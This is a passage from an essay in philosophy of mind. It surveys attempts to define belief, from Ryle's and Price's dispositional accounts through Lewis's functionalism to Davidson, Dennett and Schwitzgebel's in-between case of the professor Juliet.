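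The proposal covers too many people. In the Gifford Lectures, Price remarks that people acted for ages as if a diet rich in vitamins were good for them, before anyone had heard of vitamins. Braithwaite's requirement that the believer have the thought in mind at least sometimes easily fixes this. Price also asks what "as if p were true" means, which is harder to answer. If it means "as someone would who believed p", the definition is circular. Suppose instead it means "in a way that would suit the believer's purposes if p were true". A man who firmly believes that toadstools are poisonous, and does not want to be ill, may still eat one at breakfast because he mistakes it for a mushroom. The definition then wrongly implies that he lacks this belief. To handle such cases, we have to say that a believer acts on p when she believes that p is relevant.

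Price tried to avoid this problem with another idea of Ramsey's, that when we come to believe something we add it to our stock of premises. To believe p is then to have p in stock and be disposed to use it in working out what to do. Price thought this version was not circular. But people also reason from premises they don't believe. Price mentions King Canute, who sat by the sea and ordered back the tide to show his courtiers that he did not rule the sea. Canute used "I rule the sea" as a premise to refute it, and if we say it was never in his stock, we seem to mean that he never believed it.

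In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle holds that a belief can show itself in many ways. Someone who believes that the ice is thin is ready to say so, skate warily, imagine accidents and warn other skaters. Philosophers call this a many-track disposition, unlike a simple one such as sugar's tendency to dissolve in water. The list fits believers much better than any single action could, but Ryle leaves it open, and it is hard to know what else belongs on it. Engel notes that someone who wants his worst enemy dead may show that he believes the ice is thin by advising the enemy to step on to it. This advice belongs on the list as much as warning other skaters does, but it is hard to say why, except that both are things a person might do if he believed that the ice was thin.

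Ryle may not have wanted a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* denies that he was a behaviourist in the current philosophical sense, and the open list is some reason to agree. If he was only describing how we use "believe", the difficulty of finishing the list does not count against him, but Anna and her brother still have no definition.

### Jones's umbrella

We can see the difficulty more clearly by trying to repair a very simple definition:

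1. Jones believes that it is raining if and only if he would take an umbrella if he went out.

Perhaps Jones enjoys getting wet. He would then leave the umbrella at home, however sure he was about the rain, so we have to mention what he wants:

2. Jones believes that it is raining if and only if he would take an umbrella if he went out and wanted to stay dry.

This fails if Jones wants to stay dry but believes that his umbrella leaks:

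3. Jones believes that it is raining if and only if he would take an umbrella if he went out, wanted to stay dry and believed that the umbrella would keep him dry.

But Jones may have promised the umbrella to his wife, and may care more about the promise than about his coat:

4. Jones believes that it is raining if and only if he would take an umbrella if he went out, wanted to stay dry, believed that the umbrella would keep him dry, and did not want anything more that he believed he would lose by taking it.

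The fourth version is still wrong, because it is also true of Jones on a dry morning when he expects rain in the afternoon. More importantly, it uses "believe" twice to explain "believe". We can't replace the extra beliefs with facts, because whether Jones takes the umbrella depends on whether he thinks it leaks, not on whether it does. Nor can we get rid of "want" by defining it separately, because the obvious definition uses "believe" again: Jones wants to stay dry if and only if he would take an umbrella if he believed that it was raining.

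Almost any action fits almost any belief if the person has a suitable desire. For example, Jones may take his umbrella even though he believes the day will be perfectly dry, because he wants something to lean on.

### Geach and Chisholm

Peter Geach and Roderick Chisholm each published a version of this criticism in 1957. In *Mental Acts*, Geach discusses Ryle's example of a gardener who expects rain and so leaves the watering can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, quotes Geach's objection that we see this as the behaviour of someone who expects rain only because we take the gardener's wants for granted. A corrupt servant who wanted to ruin the garden would behave differently. Geach also mentions Samuel Johnson, who did penance in Uttoxeter market-place and may have begun by standing about bareheaded until a threatened shower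 fell. We would not guess from this that Johnson expected to get wet unless we knew that he wanted to do penance. Place observes that other critics added the point about further beliefs to Geach's argument about wants.

Chisholm (1957) has a chapter in *Perceiving* named after "intentional inexistence", the philosopher Franz Brentano's phrase for the way a state of mind can have an object that doesn't exist. James can't shoot a tiger in India unless there is one there, but he can believe that there are tigers in India even if there are none. Chisholm turns this into a test for sentences. Neither "James believes that there are tigers in India" nor its denial implies either that there are tigers in India or that there are none. He calls such sentences intentional. In his view, we never need them to describe merely physical things. Someone may say that a cash register knows that 7 and 5 are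 12, but we can say instead that if you press the keys marked "7" and "5", it will produce a slip marked "12". Chisholm holds that we can't do the same for believing unless we invent special terms that have no use outside psychology.

He supports this by testing the most promising definitions he can find, starting with expecting, which he thinks is the easiest case. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. Perhaps this means that he is in a bodily state that meeting her there would satisfy, or that failing to meet her would upset. But if Jones meets her and takes her for someone else, he will not be satisfied. If he is at the railway station but believes it is the bus terminal, he may be surprised to find her there. We can add that Jones must recognise her, know where he is and be looking for her, but then we have explained expecting using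 perceiving, believing and wanting.

Defining belief in terms of speech is no easier than defining it in terms of action. A. J. Ayer had suggested that someone who believes that there are unicorns is, among other things, disposed to utter sentences containing words that refer to unicorns. This requires an account of how words refer. In 1955 Carnap proposed, roughly, that a word applies for a speaker to whatever meets the condition under which he is willing to use it of a thing. Chisholm imagines Karl, a German speaker who sees a fox, takes it for a dog, and says yes to the question "Hund?". By Carnap's definition, Karl's word for dogs would apply to the fox. The obvious repair is to say that the word applies to things that meet the condition Karl *believes* the animal to meet. Carnap himself conceded that reference should be defined in terms of belief, but Ayer's suggestion needs a definition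 of reference that does not rely on belief.

Chisholm's argument gives some reason to doubt that any definition could succeed, but it does not prove that none could. He tried several definitions, found that each broke down in the same way, and explained why. He allowed that some simple expectations in infants and animals might be definable without intentional terms, and he left open the possibility that someone would build up belief from those.

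A belief predicts behaviour only in combination with a desire, but Place doesn't think this refutes the view that beliefs are dispositions. We can't predict the current in a wire from the voltage or the resistance alone, but Ohm's law lets us predict it from both, and nobody concludes that resistance isn't a real property of the wire. This is a good defence of the dispositional view, but it doesn't help someone who wants to define belief by behaviour without mentioning desire. It also suggests that the mistake may be trying to define belief and desire separately.

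### Pain without behaviour

Putnam offers imaginary "super-spartans" as a counterexample to the behavioural definitions. For ideological reasons, they have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when they are in pain. They feel pain and dislike it, and will say so in a pleasant, even voice. A behaviourist could answer that their children still cry, so Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born sharing their parents' outlook. He then imagines "X-worlders", who also deny all knowledge of pain. An X-worlder who touches a hot stove may think "I shall scream if this goes on", but he doesn't show or report any pain.

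A critic may object that we could never tell an X-worlder from someone who really felt no pain. Putnam agrees that we could not tell from behaviour alone, but he imagines that we find waves coming from human brains and learn to decode them into people's unspoken thoughts. If the same code worked on the X-worlders, we would have good reason to say that they were in pain, though he grants that further evidence might change our minds.

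The behaviourist's best answer is that X-worlders are still disposed to scream, because they would scream if they stopped caring about their code of honour. That may be true, but it explains pain by what people would do if they had different desires, which raises the same problem as the example of Jones and his umbrella. Putnam likewise concludes that pain produces behaviour only in the context of a person's beliefs, desires and ideological attitudes.

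His example carries over to belief only in part. We readily accept that an X-worlder is in pain because we know how pain feels, and that feeling can be there whatever his face shows. No feeling plays the same part in belief. To imagine someone who shows no outward sign of believing that the king is a fool, we have to supply something else, such as his private amusement at the king's speeches or the conclusions he draws about the next war. This secret critic is no problem for Price, since the disposition that Price calls multiform in *Another Version of the Dispositional Analysis* shows itself inwardly too. The X-worlders' stony faces are also themselves evidence of a belief, since they hide their pain because they believe that showing it would disgrace them.

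A better example for belief comes from Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality*, which describes Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground like plants. They form beliefs and hopes about the weather, but can't move and aren't disposed to do anything. If such creatures are possible, belief doesn't require even a disposition to act. Engel is sceptical of cases like this, and says that a belief with no mental causes or effects would be unbelievable. But the Weather Watchers' beliefs have mental effects, because a Watcher that believes the clouds are clearing may stop hoping for rain. So the example counts against definitions that mention only outward behaviour, but leaves room for ones that also mention what goes on inside the creature.

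### Conversation without thought

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that behaves sensibly but, he argued, has no intelligence of its own. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could fit in, say, an hour. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and types the next one. When the person answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. It could discuss the weather or the causes of the First World War as well as its programmers could.

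Nobody could build this machine. Suppose the human speaker has thirty turns and only a thousand sensible things to type at each one. The human side of the conversation alone could then go 10⁹⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Whether this matters depends on how strong an equivalence we want. If the description only has to fit the same actual cases, a machine that will never exist can't be a counterexample. If it has to fit every possible case, or have the same meaning as "thinks", the shortage of atoms is irrelevant, because the meaning of "thinks" doesn't depend on how many atoms there are.

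Block was writing about intelligence, but we can ask the same question about belief. The machine answers "Yes, it's pouring" when someone asks about the rain, and a few lines later it advises them to take a coat. A single belief would explain both replies in a person, but the machine's list stores each reply separately, and the programmers could have changed one without affecting the other. It is hard to find anything in the machine that could be a belief that it is raining. Some philosophers would still say that it believes this, because its conversation is as good as ours. They can hardly defend that claim by saying that the machine satisfies their definition of belief, since the dispute is about whether that definition is right. A behaviourist could require more than typed conversation, but Block thought that we could give a robot a stored reaction to everything its sense organs might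 detect.

### Defining belief and desire together

Ramsey and David Lewis provided the best answer to these difficulties. Ramsey showed in 1929 how to rewrite a scientific theory without its theoretical terms, and in 1972 Lewis applied the method to the mind. He proposed collecting the platitudes everybody knows about mental states, such as that people in pain usually try to relieve it. We then replace all the mental terms with variables and define the terms together.

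A theory of three sentences is enough to show how this works:

1. When light from falling rain reaches a person's eyes, it causes her to believe that it is raining.
2. When a person gets soaked, it causes her to want to stay dry.
3. When a person believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry, the two states together cause her to pick up an umbrella as she leaves the house.

We write *x* for believing that it is raining and *y* for wanting to stay dry. The theory now claims that there are two states, *x* and *y*, such that light from falling rain causes *x*, a soaking causes *y*, and *x* and *y* together cause a person to pick up an umbrella as she leaves the house. If T(*x*, *y*) abbreviates what the three sentences require of the two states, we can write this claim as ∃*x*∃*y* T(*x*, *y*), where "∃" means "there is". It contains no mental words. The definitions follow from it:

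- Jones believes that it is raining if and only if there are states *x* and *y* such that T(*x*, *y*), and Jones is in *x*.
- Jones wants to stay dry if and only if there are states *x* and *y* such that T(*x*, *y*), and Jones is in *y*.

This removes the circle because, although belief still depends on desire, we no longer have to define either one first. Lewis compared the method to a detective's account of a murder. The detective says that three people, X, Y and Z, planned the crime, that X had known the victim abroad, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. We can understand the account before we know who they are, and later find out that X was the plumber.

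Jones may be in *x* without being in *y*, in which case he believes that it is raining but leaves his umbrella at home. This was a counterexample to the first behavioural definition, but it isn't one to this definition. The case of the leaking umbrella requires another sentence, about believing that umbrellas work, with a third variable. The case of the X-worlders requires sentences about wanting to hide pain. Block's machine fails the test because its answer about the rain and its advice about the coat don't come from a single state that could be *x*. Engel's own definition of belief mentions a person's desires and inferences as well as her actions. Because it uses the word "desires", it too needs Lewis's method to avoid circularity.

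A state's functional role is the pattern of causes and effects that links it to perception, other states and action. If Lewis is right, being in a state with a certain functional role makes it true that Jones believes that it is raining, whether or not he notices anything when he looks inward. But this account depends on whether we can write out the real theory as we wrote out the toy one.

### Which platitudes, and how many

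Someone has to decide which platitudes go on the list. "People usually know what they believe" sounds like a platitude, and so does "People know why they chose what they chose", which the stockings experiment gives us reason to doubt. Anna's brother may count "Only living things believe anything" as a platitude. If we include that sentence, the definition will rule out every machine before we have examined any. If we leave it out because it is disputed, we need a way to tell disputed platitudes from real ones, and people who disagree about machines are likely to disagree about that too.

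We could instead take the defining sentences from scientific psychology. They would be better supported, but most people who use "believe" have never heard of them, so the definition could not give the word's ordinary meaning. It might still describe what belief is in humans, but it would be a poor guide to other creatures, because a theory based on experiments with people may describe features of human memory or attention that belief doesn't require.

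Lewis knew that some platitudes would turn out to be false, and he required only that most be true. Our toy theory shows why counting them is not enough. Suppose that any two of its three sentences will do, and that we keep the first two. Light from falling rain can make a person's pupils change size, and a soaking can make her shiver. The pupil change and the shivering satisfy both sentences, but they are not a belief and a desire. The third sentence matters more than the others, so we need to weight the platitudes, and it is not obvious how we could set the weights except by using our judgements about which things have beliefs.

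Two different pairs of states may also satisfy the theory. If we keep only the third sentence, *x* and *y* can change places, and we can't tell which is the belief and which is the desire. Restoring the other two sentences prevents this, but activity in the optic nerve still fits the description of *x* as well as any later state of the person's brain does. Light from falling rain causes this activity, which, together with wanting to stay dry, leads her to pick up an umbrella. We can exclude it by adding that she still believes it is raining after she shuts her eyes. Such additions improve the theory, but we can't be sure in advance that they will leave exactly one candidate. Lewis held in 1970 that if more than one set of states fits a theory perfectly, its terms don't name anything. That seems too strict for belief. If two states in Jones's brain were equally good candidates and always occurred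 together, most of us would say that he believed it was raining and that it didn't matter which state we called the belief.

Different physical states might play the role of *x* in different kinds of creature, such as people and octopuses. Lewis identified a belief with whichever state plays the role in creatures of a given kind, so a belief could be one state in people and another in octopuses. Putnam, in a note to *Brains and Behavior*, preferred to say that a mental state belongs to a creature's functional organisation, which could exist in carbon, in silicon or even in a disembodied mind. On either view, what a creature is made of doesn't by itself prevent it from having beliefs. But if the set of platitudes is very loose, too many systems will qualify as believers, and if it is very detailed, only people may qualify.

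The toy theory also covers only one belief. People can believe any number of things, so a full theory would need general sentences, such as "people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want". It would then have to explain what makes a brain state the belief that it is raining rather than the belief that it is snowing. Nobody has written out such a theory. Putnam's complaint about the behaviourists also applies here, though less severely, because Lewis did say exactly what to do with the platitudes once we had them.

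### Connections without reduction

P. F. Strawson argued in *Analysis and Metaphysics* (1992) that we shouldn't look for definitions of this kind. He distinguished reductive analysis, which breaks a concept down into simpler ones, from connective analysis, which traces how a concept is related to others in a network. Circularity ruins a reductive analysis, but it does no harm in a connective one as long as the circle is wide enough to teach us something. "A belief is an opinion" is a very small circle. We learn much more from being told that what people do depends on what they believe and want together, that beliefs respond to evidence in a way that desires don't, and that a person who discovers she has acted on a false belief is often surprised. Strawson thought that we can distinguish belief, desire and action but can't properly understand any of them without the others.

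Hacker takes a similar approach to belief in *Of the Ontology of Belief*. He sorts philosophers' views from the past two and a half centuries into three main ones, that believing is a feeling, a mental state or a disposition. He also examines how "believe" is related to neighbouring words, without trying to reduce it to them.

Strawson's connections are hard to turn into definitions by Lewis's method, which is to write the connections down and replace the mental verbs with variables. The method works best on causal connections, and some of Strawson's are not causal. Someone who believes that all the shops are shut, and that the chemist's is a shop, *should* conclude that the chemist's is shut, whether or not anything causes her to do so. The connections also hold only for the most part, and we judge case by case which exceptions matter. If we can't state the connections exactly, we can still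 describe them usefully, but we can't supply the definite statements that Lewis's method needs.

Connective analysis is therefore easier to defend than any of the definitions, partly because it is a weaker claim. Anna and her brother can use it to decide what to look for in the station machine, but not to decide how much of the network the machine could lack and still have beliefs. The machine gives out information and apparently wants nothing. Even if Strawson is right that we can't understand belief without understanding desire, it doesn't follow that a thing without desires has no beliefs. We can't understand the word "child" without understanding "parent", but a boy whose parents have both died is still their child.

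## What can justify attributing a belief without a definition

Anna's brother saw her running down the road at ten to six and said that she believed the shop shut at six. He was justified in saying so, though he could not have defined "believe". Philosophers who doubt that anyone will find a definition still disagree about what justified him. His justification may have come from the meaning of the word, a theory about what goes on inside people, the best interpretation of everything Anna says and does, or her resemblance to our ordinary picture of someone with that belief. He was justified on all four views, so we need a harder case to tell them apart.

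Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent. She has studied the evidence more closely than most people and defends this conclusion with conviction. Yet on the first day of term, the black students in her class never look bright to her. An excellent essay surprises her more if a black student wrote it than if a white student did, and the same bias affects her marking. She may know all this about herself and want to change. It is hard to say whether she believes that all races are equally intelligent.

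### Criteria and symptoms

In *The Blue Book*, Wittgenstein illustrates his distinction between criteria and symptoms with angina, here meaning a throat infection. He supposes that doctors define it as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. Finding the bacillus in a patient's blood is then a criterion of angina. An inflamed throat is only a symptom, which experience has shown to accompany angina.

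We can learn from experience that two things go together only if we can recognise each of them separately. So if running to the shop were merely a symptom of Anna's belief, people would need to have identified such beliefs in some other way and noticed that running went with them. If that other way also relied on a symptom, they would need yet another. Some of our evidence for belief must therefore count as evidence because of what "believe" means. Cases like Martin's surge of confidence in his sister's restaurant suggest that we can't avoid this conclusion by looking inward at our own beliefs and noticing how we behave when we have them, because looking inward doesn't pick out beliefs well enough.

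The bacillus comparison fails in one respect, because nothing Anna does settles what she believes the way finding the bacillus settles a diagnosis. Norman Malcolm, a former student of Wittgenstein's, discussed this problem in a 1954 review of *Philosophical Investigations*. A man who groans and holds his jaw satisfies a criterion for being in pain, but he may be rehearsing a play or acting under hypnosis. We can't make groaning a sufficient condition by adding exceptions, because nobody can list every circumstance that would show he was not in pain. Malcolm still thought we can be certain the man is in pain when nothing suggests a rehearsal, since a doubt needs some ground.

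Rogers Albritton stated the connection more exactly in 1959. On his view, the meaning of the word ensures that anyone who knows about the man's behaviour is justified in saying that he has a toothache, unless they have a special reason to be more guarded. The behaviour still doesn't entail that he has one. If Anna's brother learns that she was running for a bus, he is no longer justified in saying that she believes the shop shuts at six, though she may still believe it.

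Chihara and Fodor (1965), in *Operationalism and Ordinary Language*, argued that Wittgenstein's position rests on operationalism, the doctrine that a term's meaning lies in the procedures for applying it, and leads to a form of behaviourism. They thought he had overlooked a familiar kind of evidence. A physicist who sees a streak of droplets in a cloud chamber infers that a charged particle has passed through. The streak isn't a symptom in Wittgenstein's sense, because nobody first observed particles in some other way and then noticed that streaks went with them, nor is it part of the meaning of "charged particle". The inference is good because a particle would explain the streak and belongs to a theory that explains much else. Perhaps Anna's brother inferred her belief in the same way, as the best explanation of her running.

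This breaks the argument that symptoms must lead back to criteria, but it leaves a difficulty about what Anna's brother inferred. The physicist can say a good deal about charged particles apart from the streaks. If the brother infers only that something in Anna explains her running, that something could be a guilty conscience rather than a belief about the shop. To infer that belief in particular, he has to mean a state that tends to make people hurry when they need something from the shop, and that leaves them surprised to find it open at seven. These connections look much like criteria. Chihara and Fodor can accept them as parts of a theory while denying that any one of them is essential, and a follower of Albritton need not disagree. It is also too strong to accuse Albritton of behaviourism, since he denied that there was even an entailment, let alone the equivalence that logical behaviourists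 wanted.

Juliet's arguments and sincere avowals are criteria that justify saying she believes the races are equally intelligent, but her surprise and her marking are criteria that justify saying she doesn't. Each set of criteria is a special reason to be more guarded about the statement the other supports. We normally take people's word for what they believe, but we acquired that habit among people whose words and conduct mostly agree, and it is doubtful that the meaning of "believe" includes a rule that gives avowals priority for people like Juliet. On the criterial view, we should therefore not make either statement without qualification, and the view doesn't determine which is true.

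### Jones's theory

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described how people might have come to talk about thoughts by constructing a theory. Garfield (1989) wrote in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature* that no other piece of philosophical science fiction from that half-century had influenced the philosophy of mind as much.

Sellars imagines our ancestors talking only about public things such as rocks, rain and one another's behaviour. They can say what a person would do if it rained, and discuss what somebody's words mean and whether they are true, but they have no words for thoughts. One of them, Jones, tries to explain why people act intelligently whether they talk through what they are doing or stay silent. A hungry woman may say "Here is something to eat" before she eats, or she may just eat. Jones suggests that in both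 cases the eating results from an inner episode that resembles saying those words, and he calls such episodes thoughts. He adds that they make no sound and involve no movement of a hidden tongue.

Because Jones models thoughts on speech, he can say that a thought is about food, just as a sentence can be. Sellars insists that Jones introduces thoughts as causes of behaviour and not as experiences, such as the silent words that some of Hurlburt's volunteers reported, so the theory could be true of a woman who noticed nothing before she ate. The theory doesn't define thoughts by behaviour or say what they are made of. Jones could learn later that they were events in the brain, as chemists might learn that something they had posited was electrical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* describes this account of thinking as "proto-functionalist". It looks like the kind of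 theory from which the Ramsey-Lewis method would extract definitions, but Jones can use it without extracting any.

Jones teaches his theory to his neighbours. Tom sees Dick look at the sky and pick up his cloak, and says, "Dick is thinking that it will rain." Dick can consider the same behaviour and say, "I am thinking that it will rain." Jones then trains him. When Dick says this, Jones applauds if Dick's behaviour strongly supports it and frowns if it doesn't. In time Dick gives fairly reliable reports of his thoughts without having to observe his own behaviour.

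Dick's reports now have some authority of their own. When he sits still and says that he is thinking about his brother, his neighbours have good reason to believe him even if nothing in his behaviour supports it. Similarly, we can check a thermometer against others in an open room, then seal it in an oven and rely on a reading we can't get any other way. But the neighbours' reason comes from the occasions on which Dick's reports did fit his behaviour. Without those occasions, they could not have treated "I am thinking that p" as a report of a thought at all. Sellars holds that each of us has privileged access to our thoughts, but that this access is neither infallible nor always available.

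Sellars argues earlier in the essay that someone who says "This is green" expresses knowledge only if she knows that such remarks, made in good light, are reliable signs of green things. If the same holds for reports of thoughts, the comparison with a thermometer is incomplete, because Dick needs to know that his reports are reliable and a thermometer does not.

One objection is that Dick must already have been responding to something when Jones trained him to give the right report. If he was responding to his thoughts, it seems that introspection came first and the theory merely gave him words for what he found. Sellars answers that Dick needs the concept of a thought to notice something *as* a thought, so the noticing can't explain how he got the concept. Suppose a tired child rubs her eyes, her father says, "You're tired," and she learns to say it herself. Something in her must prompt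 the words, but she need not have classified it as tiredness beforehand. Some creatures may well be able to sort their own states before they have words for them. Sellars's story can't rule this out, because it shows only that we could have acquired reliable introspection through a public theory.

For a theorist, attributing a belief is justified when the belief explains what someone does better than the alternatives do, and a better explanation defeats the attribution. When Dick picks up his cloak, for example, the better explanation might be that he is cold. Sellars combines this with part of what Wittgenstein wanted. He holds that it is part of the concept of a thought that behaviour is evidence for it, much as the pressure of a gas is evidence about its molecules.

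No single belief about intelligence would explain everything Juliet does, but a theorist can posit two states. Tamar Gendler proposed that people like Juliet believe what they say and also have an "alief", an automatic, habitual response that doesn't change with the evidence as a belief should. Juliet's belief would then explain her arguments, and her alief her surprise. Schwitzgebel replies that the two kinds of response are not so distinct. When he starts to park in a new place, he soon sets off in the right direction without thinking, so a habit can adjust to the facts. And Juliet's considered view may not depend only on evidence, since it is bound up with her politics. His examples make it harder to assume that Juliet's automatic responses must be something other than belief, though they don't show that aliefs don't exist.

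Jones's training also shows why Juliet's reports of what she believes may be less reliable than usual. He rewarded reports that a person's behaviour strongly supported. Juliet's report that she is now thinking that the races are equal has such support, since she can immediately argue for it. Her report that she *believes* it also covers how she will mark students' work and whom she will hire, and her behaviour is too mixed for anyone to have trained her to make such reports accurately.

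### Interpretation

Donald Davidson approached belief by asking how we could understand a stranger whose language nobody had translated. Suppose the stranger, Kurt, assents to "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and usually not at other times. An interpreter could work out what the sentence meant if she knew what Kurt believed, or what he believed if she knew what it meant, but at the start she knows neither. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that Davidson broke this circle by having the interpreter assume that Kurt is mostly right about obvious matters such as the weather. She can then conjecture that "Es regnet" means that it is raining.

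Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes two parts of the principle. Coherence requires the interpreter to find a reasonable amount of consistency in Kurt's beliefs, and correspondence requires her to find that he is responding to the same features of the world as she would. Davidson thought the interpreter had to apply the principle, because if we could not find someone largely consistent and largely right, we would have no grounds for saying that he had beliefs at all, and so none for saying that they were false.

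Everything Kurt says and does is evidence of what he believes, but only when taken together. If he says "It's dry" in a downpour, he may be joking, or he may be talking about the wine. An attribution fails when a different combination of beliefs, desires and meanings makes better sense of him. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* raises questions about this starting point, and it is reasonable to ask why something an interpreter must assume to understand people should also be true of them. Davidson answers that there is nothing more to having a belief than what a fully informed interpreter could discover. That is a substantial claim, and someone who thinks beliefs are hidden causes has no reason to accept it.

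The demand for consistency may also be too strict. O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, imagines a community whose members feel morally obliged to believe whatever anyone tells them, and who therefore hold many contradictory beliefs. We can still understand them because we know about their moral code. This is a good objection to treating logical consistency as essential. It is a weaker objection to charity as a whole, because we understand these people by seeing why they believe what they do, and they could hardly tell one another anything if they were usually wrong about what was in front of them.

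Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, replaces Davidson's translator with someone who wants to predict behaviour. We can predict what a pot will do on a hot stove from physics, and when an alarm clock will ring by assuming that it works as designed. With people we usually take what Dennett calls the intentional stance. We treat the person as rational, work out what she ought to believe given what she has been in a position to learn, work out what she ought to want, and predict that she will act on those beliefs to get what she wants. In his example, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, says, "You're coming home early? … And bringing the boss to dinner?", and asks the caller to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears this can predict that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one holding a bottle. Making the same prediction from physics would require calculating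 every turn and near-collision on the way.

Dennett concludes that a system believes something when, and only when, we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief. Failed predictions count against an attribution, and so does a prediction that we could have made without it. He considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but we already knew it would, and we chose the belief and desire to fit that.

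Many philosophers object that a way of talking can be useful without being true. Navigators, for example, can steer by treating the stars as fixed to a sphere that turns round the earth. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote a 1987 passage in which Dennett summarised what interpretationists were coming to agree on. He wrote that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs", although we can't in practice do without talking about them. If that is the view, what Anna's brother said was useful but, strictly speaking, false.

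The 1981 paper has a better answer to the complaint that beliefs exist only in the eye of the beholder. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone, without needing to think of him as believing anything. But the market would have gone on in the same way if he had placed the same order by some other movements, or if a colleague had placed it. Martians who didn't see this would have missed something real, which we describe by saying that the broker wanted the shares and believed he could get them at that price. Although we choose whether to look for such patterns, our predictions succeed or fail regardless of what we choose. This doesn't show that the pattern amounts to belief, and someone who remembers Block's conversation machine will doubt that it does. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief*, accepts an extreme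 consequence of interpretationism, that a thing made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted outwardly like someone who believed it. Dennett could point out that nothing made of balsa wood could behave like that, and that any system we can predict so well in so many situations must have a rich inner organisation. As with Block's machine, this helps only if an account of belief need not cover things that could never exist.

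In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (2004), Davidson distinguishes accepting a contradiction from accepting each of two contradictory propositions separately. He thinks people can do the second because partly independent structures in the mind keep the two propositions apart. He could therefore say that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent and also believes that they are not. Dennett, by contrast, thinks the intentional stance yields no clear and stable interpretation of people who seem to hold contradictory beliefs. We can predict which side Juliet will take in a debate by attributing one belief to her, and how she will mark by attributing the other. If neither interpretation is better overall, he holds that there is no fact of the matter about which belief she has.

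### Matching a stereotype

Schwitzgebel's account develops Ryle's and Price's idea that a belief shows itself in many ways. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, counts dispositions to feel and think, as well as to act, as part of believing. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes*, adds that having an attitude is mainly a matter of matching, closely enough and in the right respects, a stereotype that ordinary people associate with it. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes going to the fridge when one wants beer, saying yes if asked, feeling surprised to find none, and concluding that one needn't go to the shop.

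This list isn't a definition of the kind Chisholm attacked, because it has no end and freely mentions wants and conclusions. Schwitzgebel also excuses some failures to match it. A skater who believes the ice is thin, for example, may keep quiet because he would love to see the others fall in. Schwitzgebel admits that such excuses must have a limit, or we could save any attribution, and that he can't state the principle that sets it. Roughly, he would reject an excuse that made the attribution useless. Until someone states that principle, we have to judge how much a given failure counts.

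Schwitzgebel contrasts Juliet with a man who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground. The man still believes that the glass will hold him, because he departs from the stereotype for that belief only in a narrow range of reactions. Juliet departs from hers widely, including in the conclusions she draws about such things as why a student failed her class. He says it is not quite right to say either that she believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't. He compares her to a computer that runs well except just after a print job. We could tell a child who wants to play a game on it that it is stable, and tell a friend who needs to print her dissertation that it isn't, but the full answer is to say when it crashes. Likewise, two black students whom Juliet has treated unfairly can truly tell each other that she doesn't think black people are as smart as white people, while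 her opponent in a debate can rely on her believing that the races are equally intelligent.

Other philosophers have defended nearly every yes-or-no answer. Aaron Zimmerman holds that Juliet believes in equality, pointing out that she knows the facts and needs no further argument. This is a strong point, and to answer it Schwitzgebel has to say that she may know the races are equal without quite believing it. David Hunter holds that she has the racist belief and wishes she didn't. Brie Gertler suggests that she has both beliefs, which Schwitzgebel finds no clearer than calling a computer both reliable and unreliable. Darrell Rowbottom would say that she switches between the two. But then we can't say what she believes while she mows the lawn, or while she marks an essay and consciously tries to correct for her bias.

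Belief is a standing state, so we should expect an answer to whether Juliet believes the races are equal even while she is mowing the lawn. Schwitzgebel goes further and denies that a judgement is a belief of any kind. He uses "judgement" for what happens when Juliet considers the question and sincerely affirms that the races are equal. A judgement usually brings a belief with it. If a colleague tells me that the department has a new chair, I will at once start taking my forms to the right office. But some judgements change little else about a person.

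He argues partly on practical grounds that if we count sincere judgement as belief, people who disavow racism can too easily assume that the rest of their conduct fits that judgement. This is a good reason to pay attention to the gap between judgement and conduct, but a weaker reason to think that belief is a profile of dispositions, since a theorist such as Gendler can describe the same gap and call only the judgement belief.

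Critics also object that a profile describes what a believer does without explaining it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, propose instead that beliefs are mental representations that cause such patterns. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, deny that divided cases favour Schwitzgebel's account. Juliet might have one stored representation that guides her arguments and another that guides her marking. Schwitzgebel replies, in a passage quoted by the writer Stephen Downes, that representationalism "overcommits on cognitive architecture". He also argues that a stored representation counts as a belief only if it has the right causes and effects, and that it may have only some of them.

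Psychologists may find that the representationalists are right about Juliet's brain. That would explain why her conduct is divided, and it would matter a great deal to anyone trying to help her change, but she would still be an in-between case. The representation behind her arguments would do only part of what a belief ordinarily does, and we would still have to decide whether that part was enough to say she has the belief.

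### The weight of Juliet's own word

Suppose Juliet is asked about herself and says, "I've just thought about it again, and I feel completely convinced." This combines an avowal with an introspective report, and we can fully accept the report that she feels convinced. On the criterial view, her sincere avowal helps to justify saying that she believes in equality, but her marking can defeat that justification. For Sellars, her word has the authority of an instrument that has proved accurate in other conditions. Davidson's interpreter has to make sense of what Juliet says along with everything else. To understand her, the interpreter can't treat her as wrong about her own beliefs most of the time, but can treat her as wrong about this one.

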